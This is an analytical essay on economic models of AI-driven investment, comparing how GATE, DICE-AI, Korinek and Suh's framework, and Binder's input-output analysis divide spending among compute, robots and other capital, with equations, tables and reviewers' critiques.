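In 2026, for example, Tesla began building a production line for Optimus, its humanoid robot, in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that had made the Model S and Model X. According to 财联社's *马斯克发布大合照* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, workers removed the car lines and installed new equipment, including a production line bought from Germany. Tesla kept the building but not the machinery, so the conversion probably saved more time than equipment. Some owners pay for flexibility in advance. Managers at one car plant told Ramey and Shapiro that they had spent an extra 10 or 15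 percent on machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

Data center servers can switch from one use to another, so Korinek and Suh's assumption that capital serves only one task does not fit compute well. If another block of cognitive tasks became automatable, investors could start automating them with servers they already owned, and the next rush into compute would be shorter. However, they could not convert those servers into equipment for physical work, such as robot arms.

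### A later rush into robots

Korinek and Suh's equations apply not only to chips but to any equipment that suddenly becomes able to do a block of tasks and is scarce at first. Robots could fit that description. The following argument extends the model and is not a result they derive.

General-purpose robots are still scarce and unreliable. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reported in September that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but their hands broke and their AI could not handle unfamiliar work. Tesla eventually wants to build a million a year at Fremont, which is more than 20 times that rate. Elon Musk said in October that the robots could be ready to ship to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

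Robots are a poor investment while they cannot do the work, even if they are scarce. If better AI models made them reliable, many physical tasks could become automatable within a short time, and the return on a robot would jump to the wage of the people it could replace, minus its running costs. Investment could then go mostly to robots until their return fell to that of other capital. If these tasks were a fifth as large as all the tasks machines already did, the target stock of robots in the economic model would be worth a fifth of existing capital.

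The incentive could be stronger for robots than it was for compute. Korinek and Suh assume that any worker can do any task, so their model has a single wage. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper published by Anthropic, AI slows wage growth in cognitive occupations and speeds it up elsewhere. If that happened, physical work would have become more expensive by the time robots could take it over.

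A robot-only phase would probably be short, however. Servers lose their value quickly and robots need compute, so the return on compute would recover as old servers wore out and more robots came into use. Server purchases would probably be among the first to resume.

This can happen only in a model that distinguishes compute from physical automation. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computer systems can control whatever machinery a task requires, and where necessary treats compute as a bundle of energy and computing resources that does both cognitive and physical work. In this model, output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

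An expected rush into robots should also change what investors do before it begins. Bertola and Caballero show that when owners cannot undo an investment, they should stop buying before demand peaks, or they will be left with more capital than they want. Investors who are confident that robots will soon work might therefore stop adding servers while compute still earns more than other capital, unless they expect robots to need those servers.

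Uncertainty about when robots will be able to generalize favors waiting. *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm* concludes that a firm that doesn't know future demand should build much less capacity if it can't reverse its investments. Kermani and Ma likewise find that uncertainty reduces investment more in industries where equipment has a low resale value. A robot factory full of custom machinery is therefore a risky purchase while robots still can't generalize. If most investors wait for proof that robots can, few factories will be ready when it comes, and robots will be even scarcer when the rush to invest in automation begins.

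## GATE: a planner that chooses between compute and other capital

In *GATE*, the planner has to pay for AI progress, and expanding quickly costs extra. In Korinek and Suh's economy, by contrast, the advance that sets off the rush into compute comes from outside the model, and equipment has a constant price.

### What the planner can buy

Each year the planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment:

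Y = consumption + I_Q + I_H + I_S + I_K

The planner invests I_Q in computing hardware, I_H in hardware research, I_S in software research, and I_K in all other capital, from office buildings to robots. None of these amounts can be negative, so the planner can let factories wear out but cannot turn them into servers. It also divides compute between training and running models, and assigns people to tasks.

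The model is too complex to solve with a formula. Epoch AI's program starts with a guess for every year and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction raises welfare. It typically plans 160 years ahead and reports the first 80.

The two stocks of equipment change as follows:

dQ/dt = H·i_Q − 0.30·Q

dK/dt = i_K − 0.065·K

Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power that one dollar buys, and K is other capital. Each year the planner installs equipment worth i_Q for compute and i_K for other capital, but adjustment costs raise its spending to I_Q and I_K. Compute depreciates by 30 percent a year and other capital by 6.5 percent.

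The 30 percent annual depreciation rate for compute comes from the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, whose graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average. That rate may be too pessimistic, since many of the replacements installed in 2017 lasted longer. It covers only physical failure. Obsolescence enters separately through H, which initially grows at 27.5 percent a year, so the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 22 percent a year. To earn a net return of 10 percent, compute has to add about 55 cents of output a year per dollar invested, and other capital 16.5 cents, before adjustment costs.

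Effective compute is Q multiplied by software efficiency, S. Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware designs help only with chips bought afterwards. Research speeds up both, but with sharply diminishing returns:

growth rate of S = θ·S^(−0.32)·I_S^0.14

Here θ is a constant, and the negative exponent on S means that each further improvement is harder to find. Doubling the research budget speeds up software progress by only 10 percent. Software research is still good value for the planner because spending starts at only $5 billion a year. A tenfold increase would cost another $45 billion a year and raise the initial growth rate of software efficiency from 70 to 97 percent a year.

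### How compute becomes labor

With default settings, world output is

Y = A·T^0.65·K^0.35

A is a constant, and T combines all the labor tasks in the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between them. Each AI worker adds as much as one human worker on tasks that AI can do, while only people contribute to the other tasks.

Partial automation can raise output a lot in this setup. If AI does 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantities and everyone who did them moves to the other 70 percent, T becomes 2.5 times as large as it would be without AI, and output rises by 80 percent even with no additional K. If displaced workers cannot change tasks, output rises by 43 percent.

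AI can do 10 percent of tasks at the start, and the planner has to train much larger models to automate the rest. With the default settings, the largest training run has to grow more than 200-fold in effective compute before AI can do any more tasks. After that, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percent of all tasks, until AI can do all of them at roughly 200 million times the effective compute of the first run. Much of the early spending on training therefore brings in no revenue at first.

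The output formula also determines the long-run mix of capital. The elasticity of substitution between T and K is 1, so once AI can do every task, compute earns 65 percent of income and other capital earns 35 percent, however good the software gets. If prices are steady by then and capital must earn a net return of 10 percent, the planner would hold about 77 cents of compute for every dollar of other capital, or less after adjustment costs. The early surge of investment in compute therefore leads to a fairly balanced mix.

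### The cost of expanding quickly

Adjustment costs for other capital are quadratic:

I_K = i_K + a_K·i_K²/(2K)

The timescale a_K is one year by default. For compute, Epoch AI uses a steeper formula. If V is the value of the existing computing power at current prices, then

I_Q = V/(χ·a_Q)·[(1 + a_Q·i_Q/V)^χ − 1]

The default timescale a_Q is two years and the exponent χ is 4. An exponent of 2 would give the same quadratic form as for other capital. The table shows the cost under these formulas for each dollar of equipment installed.

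| Equipment installed in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Cost per dollar of compute | Cost per dollar of other capital |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $1.21 | $1.03 |
| 30% | $2.31 | $1.15 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.50 |
| 200% | $39.00 | $2.00 |

Replacing worn-out equipment alone costs $2.31 per dollar of compute, compared with $1.03 per dollar of other capital. Some evidence supports the two-year timescale, since new chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years to build in a sample of 635 projects. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgment that the chip supply chain is unusually hard to expand.

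*GATE* incorrectly states that with a timescale of one year and quadratic costs, investing 100 percent of the capital stock in a year loses "around 70%" to adjustment costs. The equation gives 27 percent. If x is the equipment installed as a share of the stock, spending the value of the whole stock means that x + x²/2 = 1, so x is 0.73. The description apparently gives the share that survives as the share lost. The entry for compute repeats the sentence, but with compute's actual default settings, the loss would be 63 percent.

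If the program uses the equation, the simulations are unaffected. But a user who relied on the description would think ordinary capital was much harder to expand than it is in the model.

### A very large bill in the first year

According to Epoch AI's launch post for *GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. The planner spends this money years before AI produces much, and takes some of it from conventional capital. In the default simulation at launch, the planner immediately put 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI.

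*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports an even higher figure for 2025, $25 trillion or 24 percent of output. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI do the work behind much of that income, so reaching it even a few years sooner is worth a great deal.

Very little of the $25 trillion would end up as extra chips. The compute available for running AI at the start of the simulation would cost about $10 billion at the model's initial hardware price. Using an outside estimate of all the world's AI hardware, which *GATE* cites, would raise that figure to about $300 billion. Some of the $25 trillion actually goes to research, but even if the planner spent all of it on hardware in one year, more than 90 percent would go to adjustment costs with either starting figure. The 24 percent is therefore better understood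 as how much the planner would pay to expand quickly than as how much equipment it plans to install.

The planner can free up money for compute by delaying the replacement of conventional capital, and output falls little at first because that capital wears out slowly. Replacing a year's losses on a stock of $450 trillion takes about $29 trillion, or 27 percent of output. If the planner skipped all of it for a year, output in the following year would be only about 2.3 percent lower. The loss grows if the planner keeps skipping replacement, but a few years of low investment in factories and buildings can pay for a lot of compute.

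The model's starting values may explain part of the shift, which the launch post attributes to the incentive to automate sooner. At the start, another dollar of ordinary capital adds about 8.6 cents of output a year, or 2.1 cents after depreciation. The planner discounts the future at 5 percent a year, so that return is too low to justify replacing everything that wears out. With the same settings but no growth and no AI, the planner would eventually let ordinary capital shrink by more than a third.

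### How much caution changes the result

Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme. The first is an *R&D wedge*, which makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, just as a company ignores benefits that go to its competitors. With a wedge of 10, the planner treats research spending as a tenth as effective as it is. Potlogea and Ho found that this barely changed AI investment in 2025. This is probably because the wedge applies only to research, so chips remain as attractive as before.

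Uncertainty about how far automation can go matters more. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that automation will stop at 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it can reach 100 percent. The planner can't tell which is true until training runs are large enough to pass the 30 percent mark, which requires a lot of spending. Together with the R&D wedge, this uncertainty lowers first-year AI investment from 24 to about 15 percent of output. That is still enormous, but the drop shows that much of the spending depends on confidence that AI will eventually do nearly everything.

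The third addition prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. The table summarizes the reported growth rates with and without the additions.

| Settings | Share of tasks automated | Annual growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 30% | Above 20% |
| Default | 50–70% | Above 30% |
| All three additions | 40% | 12% |
| All three additions | About 100% | Above 30% |

The shares count the tasks that AI can do, whether or not it does them. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They put more weight on the general pattern, in which growth accelerates long before automation is complete. That pattern depends on what counts as a task AI can do, which is where the absence of robots matters most.

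### Physical work without robots

*GATE* does not distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, so in the model AI can do every job, including fixing pipes and picking fruit, without a robot. Epoch AI acknowledges this in its launch post and gives the immediate allocation of 20 percent of output to AI as an example of the unrealistic results.

The running costs in *GATE* cover compute but not the machines that physical work requires. The model ranks tasks by difficulty, and AI workers need more compute for the harder ones. At the starting hardware price, the minimum compute for one worker costs about $30 for the task in the middle of the ranking and about $1 million for the hardest. If a warehouse job were in the middle, the planner could replace a warehouse worker with $30 of hardware once training was advanced enough, with no added cost for the machine that lifts the boxes.

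The planner can change when tasks become automatable, but not their order. Spending more on training brings the next task forward. The planner cannot automate warehouse work sooner by buying better robot arms, or postpone it because robots are scarce.

Epoch AI left out the distinction because it would make the model harder to compute and because nobody has reliable measurements of how much physical tasks are worth relative to others, or of how robots, compute and output are related. *GATE* also leaves out training data, which can be especially expensive to gather for work in the physical world. These are sensible reasons to start with a simpler model, but without the distinction, its split between compute and other capital cannot serve as a split between chips and robots.

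### What a stock of robots would change

The rest of this argument is an inference from *GATE*'s equations, not a result that Epoch AI has published. The simplest extension gives robots their own stock and requires one robot for each AI worker on a physical task. Work done on such a task would be

people + the smaller of (AI workers, robots)

Compute alone would achieve much less if half of all tasks were physical and there were no robots to do them. With people moving freely between tasks and no additional non-compute capital, unlimited AI on the other half would raise output to at most about 3.1 times its level without AI. In the published model, AI can eventually do every task, and output keeps growing as the planner adds compute and other capital.

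Replacing half of *GATE*'s labor force, or 1.8 billion people, with one $20,000 robot each would cost $36 trillion before adjustment costs. Robots that worked day and night would reduce the number needed, but capable general-purpose machines might cost much more than $20,000. In either case, for all but the harder tasks in *GATE*'s ranking, the robots would cost far more than the compute.

Including robots in K matters most for adjustment costs. Suppose the world's robots are worth $100 billion and the planner spends $1 trillion on new ones in a year. If robots are part of a $450 trillion stock that the planner is already replacing at the normal rate, the extra trillion loses only about 6 percent to adjustment costs. If robots were a separate stock, the loss would be 64 percent with the same quadratic formula and 90 percent with the steeper formula for compute. The separate stock is more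 realistic because an industry that starts small cannot draw on the capacity of the whole construction and machinery sector, although some existing factories could switch to making robots.

A planner who knew all this would probably spend less on compute in the first year. Part of the reward for early training is the income from physical tasks, which would not arrive until robots could do them. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a five-year delay cuts the present value of a future gain by 22 percent, and by more if people get richer during the delay. The planner would still surge investment into compute first, because the reward from cognitive tasks would remain.

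The planner would have to start spending on robots before AI could run them well, because adjustment costs would make it expensive to expand a tiny stock of robots quickly later. As robots came into service, the planner would buy more compute to control them, so compute spending would rise a second time. If robots eventually made the economy much larger, total compute spending could end up higher than it would with people still doing the physical work, even if its first peak were smaller.

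How much the first peak would shrink depends mainly on the value of physical tasks and the difficulty of building robots, which Epoch AI said it could not measure well. The uncertainty test gives a rough idea. In that test, a planner who thinks automation may stop at 30 percent of tasks still spends about 15 percent of output on AI, and a planner who doubts that robots will ever work well is in a similar position. But the test leaves out the cost of robots if automation succeeds, so 15 percent is probably still too high for an economy that has to build them.

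### Reviews and replies

Epoch AI published outside reviews along with the model. In one of them, the economist Ben Golub called the model impressive and recommended publication. He particularly liked its separation of hardware progress from software progress, and knew of no earlier model that had it. He also approved of the limits that scarce human work places on growth in the model.

Golub mainly criticizes the fixed elasticity between tasks. As AI improves, it may turn from an assistant that makes experts more productive into a manager that replaces them, and a constant elasticity cannot capture that shift. A changing elasticity would also affect the investment split, because the right response to cheaper AI is opposite for complements and substitutes. *GATE* concedes that the real relationship is likely to be more complex and to change over time, and leaves modeling it to later versions.

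Golub also objected to the idea that an economy accumulates labor. In Golub's view, it accumulates software and specialized equipment, while an AI worker is just a program that someone can switch on or off. *GATE* defends the term as a metaphor that keeps the model simple and emphasizes that AI could eventually do all human work. Golub's description is more useful for dividing investment because it draws attention to the equipment each worker needs, which for a physical job includes a robot.

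The review asks for a fuller explanation of the adjustment costs and for experiments with taxes and subsidies. It also questions the assumption behind the R&D wedge. Companies ignore some benefits of AI research, but they also ignore some of its dangers, so society may not be investing too little. The published model can represent policies that raise or lower AI investment, but its welfare measure doesn't include those dangers.

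In *Comments from Ryan*, based on about three hours of reading and feedback, Greenblatt says *GATE* explains better than earlier models how AI earns money through automation and how that money pays for more chip factories. This feedback loop is central to the investment surge. The model covers chip production in more detail than robot production, giving only the former its own technology, research and adjustment costs.

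The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, were more skeptical, putting the chance of 23 percent growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell pointed out that the model requires a single number for how readily any task can replace any other, including trimming hedges and driving buses. Both thought the curve linking compute to automation was largely made up. This complaint is fair, because the early surge depends on the planner knowing in advance that enough compute will automate everything.

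Fradkin gave the example of their podcast's transcript. AI now produces it almost automatically, but without AI there would probably be no transcript, so automating that task adds little to the podcast's value. *GATE* gives every task the same weight, so it would count this automation as a larger gain.

Potlogea and Ho reply that skeptics criticize the model for omitting robotics, the slow spread of new technology, and the power of large companies to restrict output. Some AI researchers, they add, find it too conservative because it leaves out growth in general productivity and a rapid self-improvement of AI software that needs little new hardware. Potlogea and Ho also worry that adding one bottleneck after another could amount to forcing the model to give a preferred answer. That concern is reasonable for arbitrary brakes on growth, but robots are equipment that the planner would have to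 buy, so leaving them out affects what the model is supposed to calculate.

The GATE paper does not settle why real investment is so far below the model's optimum. Its possible explanations include expected regulation and taxes, investors' dislike of uncertainty, and the unknown cost of automating physical tasks. The paper still treats the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weaker because the model leaves out robots, and investors may be right to expect smaller returns from compute alone.

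No later version with robots appears to exist. Epoch AI still describes the original model in its current documentation. It also warns that the search for the best path can go wrong for some settings, and recommends changing a parameter slightly to see whether a surprising result holds.

### A different planner: DICE-AI

A climate model offers a useful comparison because its planner also chooses between AI and other capital but spends far less on AI. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a well-known model in which a planner weighs economic growth against damage from global warming. The result, DICE-AI, has two separate stocks:

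K(t+1) = (1 − δ)·K(t) + I(t)

K_AI(t+1) = (1 − δ)·K_AI(t) + I_AI(t)

In the model, chips and machinery wear out at the same rate δ, and neither has adjustment costs. The model therefore lacks two of the main reasons for treating them differently in *GATE*.

AI investment in DICE-AI is broader and vaguer than spending on compute. Ye and colleagues built the initial stock from Stanford University's AI investment figures, without separating chips, software and research. Their emissions figures imply that this stock was worth about $950 billion. They describe AI capital as energy-hungry data centers, but in the equations it is simply an input that combines with workers to produce "AI output".

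AI output raises general productivity, and it also increases γ, the weight of capital in the formula for total output:

Y = A·K^γ·L^(1−γ)

A higher γ represents machinery and robots taking over manual work. The robots are part of K, so the planner cannot choose how many to buy. AI makes physical equipment more important in this model, whereas in *GATE* it does physical work without that equipment.

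Leaving climate damage aside, the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and then rises. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the two effects of AI output. The boost to productivity is most valuable early and fades as new ideas become harder to find. The shift toward capital brings its benefits slowly, so it raises AI investment later in the century.

The formula suggests another reason for the later rise. A small increase in γ raises output in proportion to the logarithm of K/L, the capital per worker. AI investment that makes capital more important therefore becomes more valuable as machinery accumulates. This timing is almost the reverse of *GATE*'s, where the planner rushes to buy compute before AI can do much.

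The amounts are also much smaller. If AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and climate policy stays weak, the best AI investment rate is 1.96 percent of output in 2050 and 3.25 percent in 2100. If AI is more like an industrial revolution, the rate in 2100 is 5.1 percent with weak climate policy and 12.7 percent if governments limit warming to 2°C. Stricter policy raises the rate because AI investment earns more when climate change does less damage to the economy.

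Most of the difference from *GATE* comes from what the two models allow AI to do. Ye and colleagues chose their settings so that output per person grows by about 2.1 percent a year in the first case and 4.1 percent by 2100 in the second. Human labor is always necessary in DICE-AI, so there is no gain from automating everything and little reason to spend a quarter of world output on automating sooner.

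Even so, the industrial-revolution case includes a small version of *GATE*'s early shift. AI is so profitable at first that the planner moves investment away from the rest of the economy, and capital there wears out faster than it is replaced. Emissions from the rest of the economy fall temporarily while emissions from AI capital rise.

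## What a fully automated economy would build

*GATE* and DICE-AI count robots as ordinary capital. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder gives robots and servers separate prices and puts them in the same accounts as steel mills and power plants. The first part of the series estimates that an economy could double in size about once a year if machines did all the work and owners reinvested all the output. Most of what it built would be buildings and machinery, and only a small part would be robot bodies and data centers.

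The data come from *input-output tables*, official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Binder uses the US tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, along with figures for the equipment and buildings each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief projected in 1945 how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points.

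### Where each industry's output goes

The calculation starts from a material balance:

x = A·x + B·(dx/dt) + D·x + c + e

Here x lists the annual output of every industry. A·x is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in cars. B is the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of annual output, so B·(dx/dt) is the new capital needed to expand output. D·x is the capital that replaces what wears out, c is household consumption, and e is exports.

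Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance becomes

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount. This is the *von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest rate at which an economy can expand when it reinvests all its output in the best proportions.

A hypothetical economy with two industries shows how it works. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year, and production requires the following:

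| Needed per $1 of annual output | Machinery industry | Steel industry |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Machinery in place | $0.75 | $1.00 |

Making $100 of machinery a year takes $40 of steel. The steel industry uses a fifth of its own output, so it has to make $50. Together the two industries need $75 + $50 = $125 of machinery in place. Each year, $12.50 of the new machinery replaces what wears out, and the other $87.50 expands the stock by 70 percent. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles every ln 2/0.7 = 0.99 years.

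Net returns are also equal here. A dollar of machinery in the steel industry earns 80 cents after paying for steel, or 70 cents after wear. In the machinery industry, 75 cents of equipment earns 60 cents after paying for steel, which is also 80 cents per dollar. In general, at the prices that go with the fastest growth, every industry earns the same net return, which equals the growth rate, so the von Neumann path applies the equal-returns rule to every industry at once.

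A real economy starts with the wrong proportions to grow this fast. The US makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal, as Binder explains in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### Robots and compute in place of wages

Binder first treats labor as free, then adds two industries to supply it. One makes robot bodies, which other firms buy and own. The other runs data centers and sells compute as a service. Each firm needs compute in proportion to all the wages it pays today, and robot bodies in proportion to the wages it pays for physical work.

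| | Robot body | Server installation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $30,000 | $425,000 |
| Human workers replaced | About 4 | About 130 |
| Capital per dollar of annual wages replaced | $0.10 | $0.05 |

A robot replaces about four people because it works nearly around the clock. The server installation consists of a $275,000 server with eight AI chips, plus its share of the building, cooling, power equipment and networking. The server performs about 30 petaFLOP/s, or 30 million billion calculations per second. Binder uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 petaFLOP/s is plausibly enough to match a human brain, so a server could do the work of 30 people at any moment. Because a person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, a server running continuously could replace about 130 employees.

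Suppose that in the two-industry economy wages equal 30 percent of output, all the work is physical, and the machinery industry makes the robots and servers. Replacing $45 of wages takes $4.50 of robots and $2.25 of data centers, which raises total capital from $125 to $131.75 and lowers growth from 0.70 to 0.66 a year. If robots and compute cost ten times as much, total capital rises to $192.50 and growth falls to 0.42.

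The full calculation follows the same pattern. The table gives Binder's annual growth rates, with doubling times in years in parentheses.

| How intensively plants run | Free labor | Central costs | Tenfold costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current operations | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.33 (2.1) |
| Full capacity within current shifts | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Emergency, with staff at all hours | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.88) | 0.46 (1.5) |
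| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 (0.50) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, since robots don't need shifts but machines still need maintenance and time to cool.

At current operating levels, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut growth by about 40 percent and add almost a year to the doubling time. Binder understates this effect in a later article, which says the increase would not affect growth significantly. The broad conclusion still holds, because an economy that doubles every two years would be growing far faster than any economy today.

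Other adjustments matter about as much. At emergency operating levels, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.70 if mining and fuel extraction need twice as much capital, and to 0.59 if delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If people also consume the optimal amount in a standard model of saving, growth falls to 0.32.

The result isn't specific to American industry. Using coarser tables and assuming free labor, Binder gets 0.54 for the US, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. Forethought also estimated, using a separate method, that automated physical infrastructure could replicate itself about once a year.

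### How quickly robots and servers pay for themselves

Binder values labor at $30 an hour, so a robot that works every hour of the year does $262,800 of work. It earns back its $30,000 price in 0.114 years, or just under six weeks, which matches Binder's figure.

Binder's figure of "about a week" for the server installation to pay for itself does not follow from the inputs. Compute equivalent to 30 workers, running all year at $30 an hour per worker, does about $7.9 million of work, so the $425,000 installation would pay for itself in 2.8 weeks. Using the $70,000 annual cost of a worker from Binder's appendix would shorten this to 2.4 weeks. Even the server alone, without the building or cooling, would take more than a week and a half. The error doesn't affect the growth rates, because the model uses the full cost of the installation.

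Servers pay for themselves sooner than robots, but that does not make them the better purchase for physical work, which requires both. A robot working around the clock needs a thirtieth of a server installation, or about $14,000 of compute capital, to control it. Together they cost about $44,000 and pay for themselves in almost nine weeks. Compute is therefore about a third of the capital that replaces a physical worker.

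These payback times leave out running costs and assume that machine labor continues to sell for $30 an hour. As robots and servers multiplied, the price of labor would fall, and payback would take longer.

The estimate of the brain's compute is a much bigger source of uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If an AI worker needed 100 times the central estimate, a server would take more than five years to pay for itself. In the two-industry economy, data centers would rise from less than 2 percent of all capital to 63 percent, and growth would fall to 0.18 a year. Binder's finding that compute plays a small role therefore depends heavily on AI workers being about as efficient as the central estimate implies. Binder thinks a shortfall in efficiency would not last long, because the cost of running models keeps falling.

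### Mostly buildings and machinery

The fastest-growing economy makes a very different mix of goods from today's:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share on the fastest path |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
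| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

In the last two rows, the robot figure is almost three times the data center figure. The robot figure is the value of new robot bodies, while the data center figure is the revenue that operators earn from selling compute. The chips those operators buy are counted under electronics. The ratio therefore doesn't show how much this economy spends on robots relative to compute.

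By Binder's inputs, an installation that costs $425,000 earns about $140,000 a year, so data centers that earn 0.5 percent of output are worth roughly 1.5 percent of a year's output. Expanding that stock at a rate of 0.56 to 0.79 a year would take 0.9 to 1.2 percent of output, and replacing worn-out equipment would add a little to that. Spending on compute would therefore be close to the 1.4 percent of output spent on robot bodies.

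Robot and chip production are both small next to construction and machinery, whose combined output is more than ten times as large. Physical automation includes automated factories as well as robots, so it gets nearly all the investment. A robot arm is cheap compared with the foundry or assembly plant where it works, so comparing only the prices of robots and chips would miss most of the cost of automating physical production.

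### Why *GATE* gives compute a much larger share

In *GATE*, compute eventually earns 65 percent of all income. Binder's 0.5 percent is not directly comparable because it is a share of total sales, which count steel once when a mill sells it and again when it is part of a finished machine. Most of the gap is still real, and it comes mainly from the models' different assumptions about cheap labor.

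Binder's first calculation uses fixed proportions, meaning that a factory needs the same amount of labor for each unit of output whatever labor costs. If machines do the same work for a fiftieth of the price, the factory spends a fiftieth as much on labor. *GATE* combines labor with other capital in a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so labor's share of income stays the same however cheap labor gets.

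A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose labor earns 65 percent of income and other capital 35 percent, and AI then does the same work at a fraction p of its former cost. With an elasticity of substitution σ, the ratio of the two shares becomes

compute's share/other capital's share = (0.65/0.35)·p^(1−σ)

At Binder's prices, a server that rents for $140,000 a year replaces about $9.1 million of wages, so p is about 0.015. At this value of p, compute's share of income depends heavily on σ. It is 3 percent with fixed proportions (σ = 0), 19 percent when σ is 0.5, and 65 percent when σ is 1.

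For a price change this large, the right assumption seems to lie between a constant share and fixed proportions, as the limited evidence on elasticities suggests. With a constant share, the economy would use about 65 times as much labor for each dollar of other capital as it does now, and it's hard to see how a building site could use 65 times as many workers with the same cranes. Fixed proportions would mean that nobody finds any new use for nearly free labor, which also seems unlikely.

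The models also differ in which uses of compute they include. Binder's calculation assumes AI can already do every job, so compute only runs the workers, with none used for training or research. Because *GATE*'s planner has to pay for training first, a long period of heavy spending on chips could come before the economy Binder describes. Once AI can do every task, the models still disagree about substitution but no longer about training.

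### Production methods designed for expensive labor

Binder's first calculation holds technology at its 2017 level, apart from the advances needed to automate labor. Binder argues that an economy that builds its own workers can grow by making more copies of what it already has. Economists might object that lasting growth requires new ideas, but Binder's argument is sound for as long as materials and energy last.

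Today's production methods are also a poor guide to what a fully automated economy would build, because companies chose them when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets these methods adapt but still assumes no new technology.

The most certain saving comes from eliminating everything that exists only for human workers, such as office buildings, payroll departments and driver's cabs. Doing this, and building as fast as the best current projects, gives growth of 0.88 a year at emergency operating levels. Bringing ordinary plants closer to the best ones adds a little more. Plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, but Binder attributes only about a third of the productivity spread between plants to management, research, information technology and education,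 which AI could supply.

Cheaper, less durable equipment could add more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine does nearly all of its work when it is a negligible part of the capital stock. It therefore makes sense to build something cheaper that wears out sooner. The evidence for how far this could go is weak, because the limits for each type of equipment are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

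Firms would also use more labor and less machinery, since Binder estimates that robots and compute can replace a worker for about 8 percent of the current wage. When the model allows this substitution, half of all industries cut their other equipment per unit of output by more than 50 percent, and half more than double their robots and compute. Robots and compute would make up a larger share of investment than in the first calculation. The split between robots and compute would probably change less, because each additional physical worker needs both.

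With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 with the more optimistic limits on equipment. Binder then looks instead at methods that American industry has already used. A steel mill from 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but tied up less capital per ton, which is an advantage when labor is nearly free. A computer program picks the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across years. Growth is 1.12 a year when Binder uses only the products that can be compared in physical units and removes what exists for human workers. With all 97 industries and the savings from better management and less durable equipment, it is 1.69 to 1.84.

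Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Rates in the lower half of that range are much better supported, because the higher ones require several uncertain savings to add up.

Construction delays limit how much these savings help. In Binder's simplest version, an economy that would grow at a rate b without delays, but needs a time τ to put new capital into service, grows at the rate g that solves

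g = b·e^(−g·τ)

With a delay of six months, doubling b from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth from 0.59 to 0.98, a gain of about two thirds. With a delay of two years, the same doubling raises growth by less than half. Once equipment is productive enough, shortening the delay raises growth more than improving the equipment further.

Rapid growth also changes the comparison between servers and robots. Chips lose value quickly, which is a serious drawback in today's economy but would matter much less in a fast-growing one. In the earlier example with a net return of 10 percent, servers had to earn 46 cents a year per dollar invested and robots 20 cents, less than half as much. When every other investment returns 80 percent, servers have to earn $1.16 and robots 90 cents.

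### Dollars, tons and prices

The tables record 2017 purchases in dollars, and full automation would change prices drastically. One could reasonably doubt whether the tables apply at all to an economy where labor costs almost nothing.

This does not affect the growth rate because, as Binder explains in the third part, changing a good's price only rescales the table. In the two-industry economy, suppose the price of steel halves while the physical methods stay the same. The machinery industry now uses $20 of steel to make $100 of machinery, and the steel industry's output is worth $25 instead of $50. But each dollar of steel now represents twice as many tons, so it takes $2 of machinery to produce. The economy still needs $75 + $50 = $125 of machinery, and it still grows at 70 percent a year.

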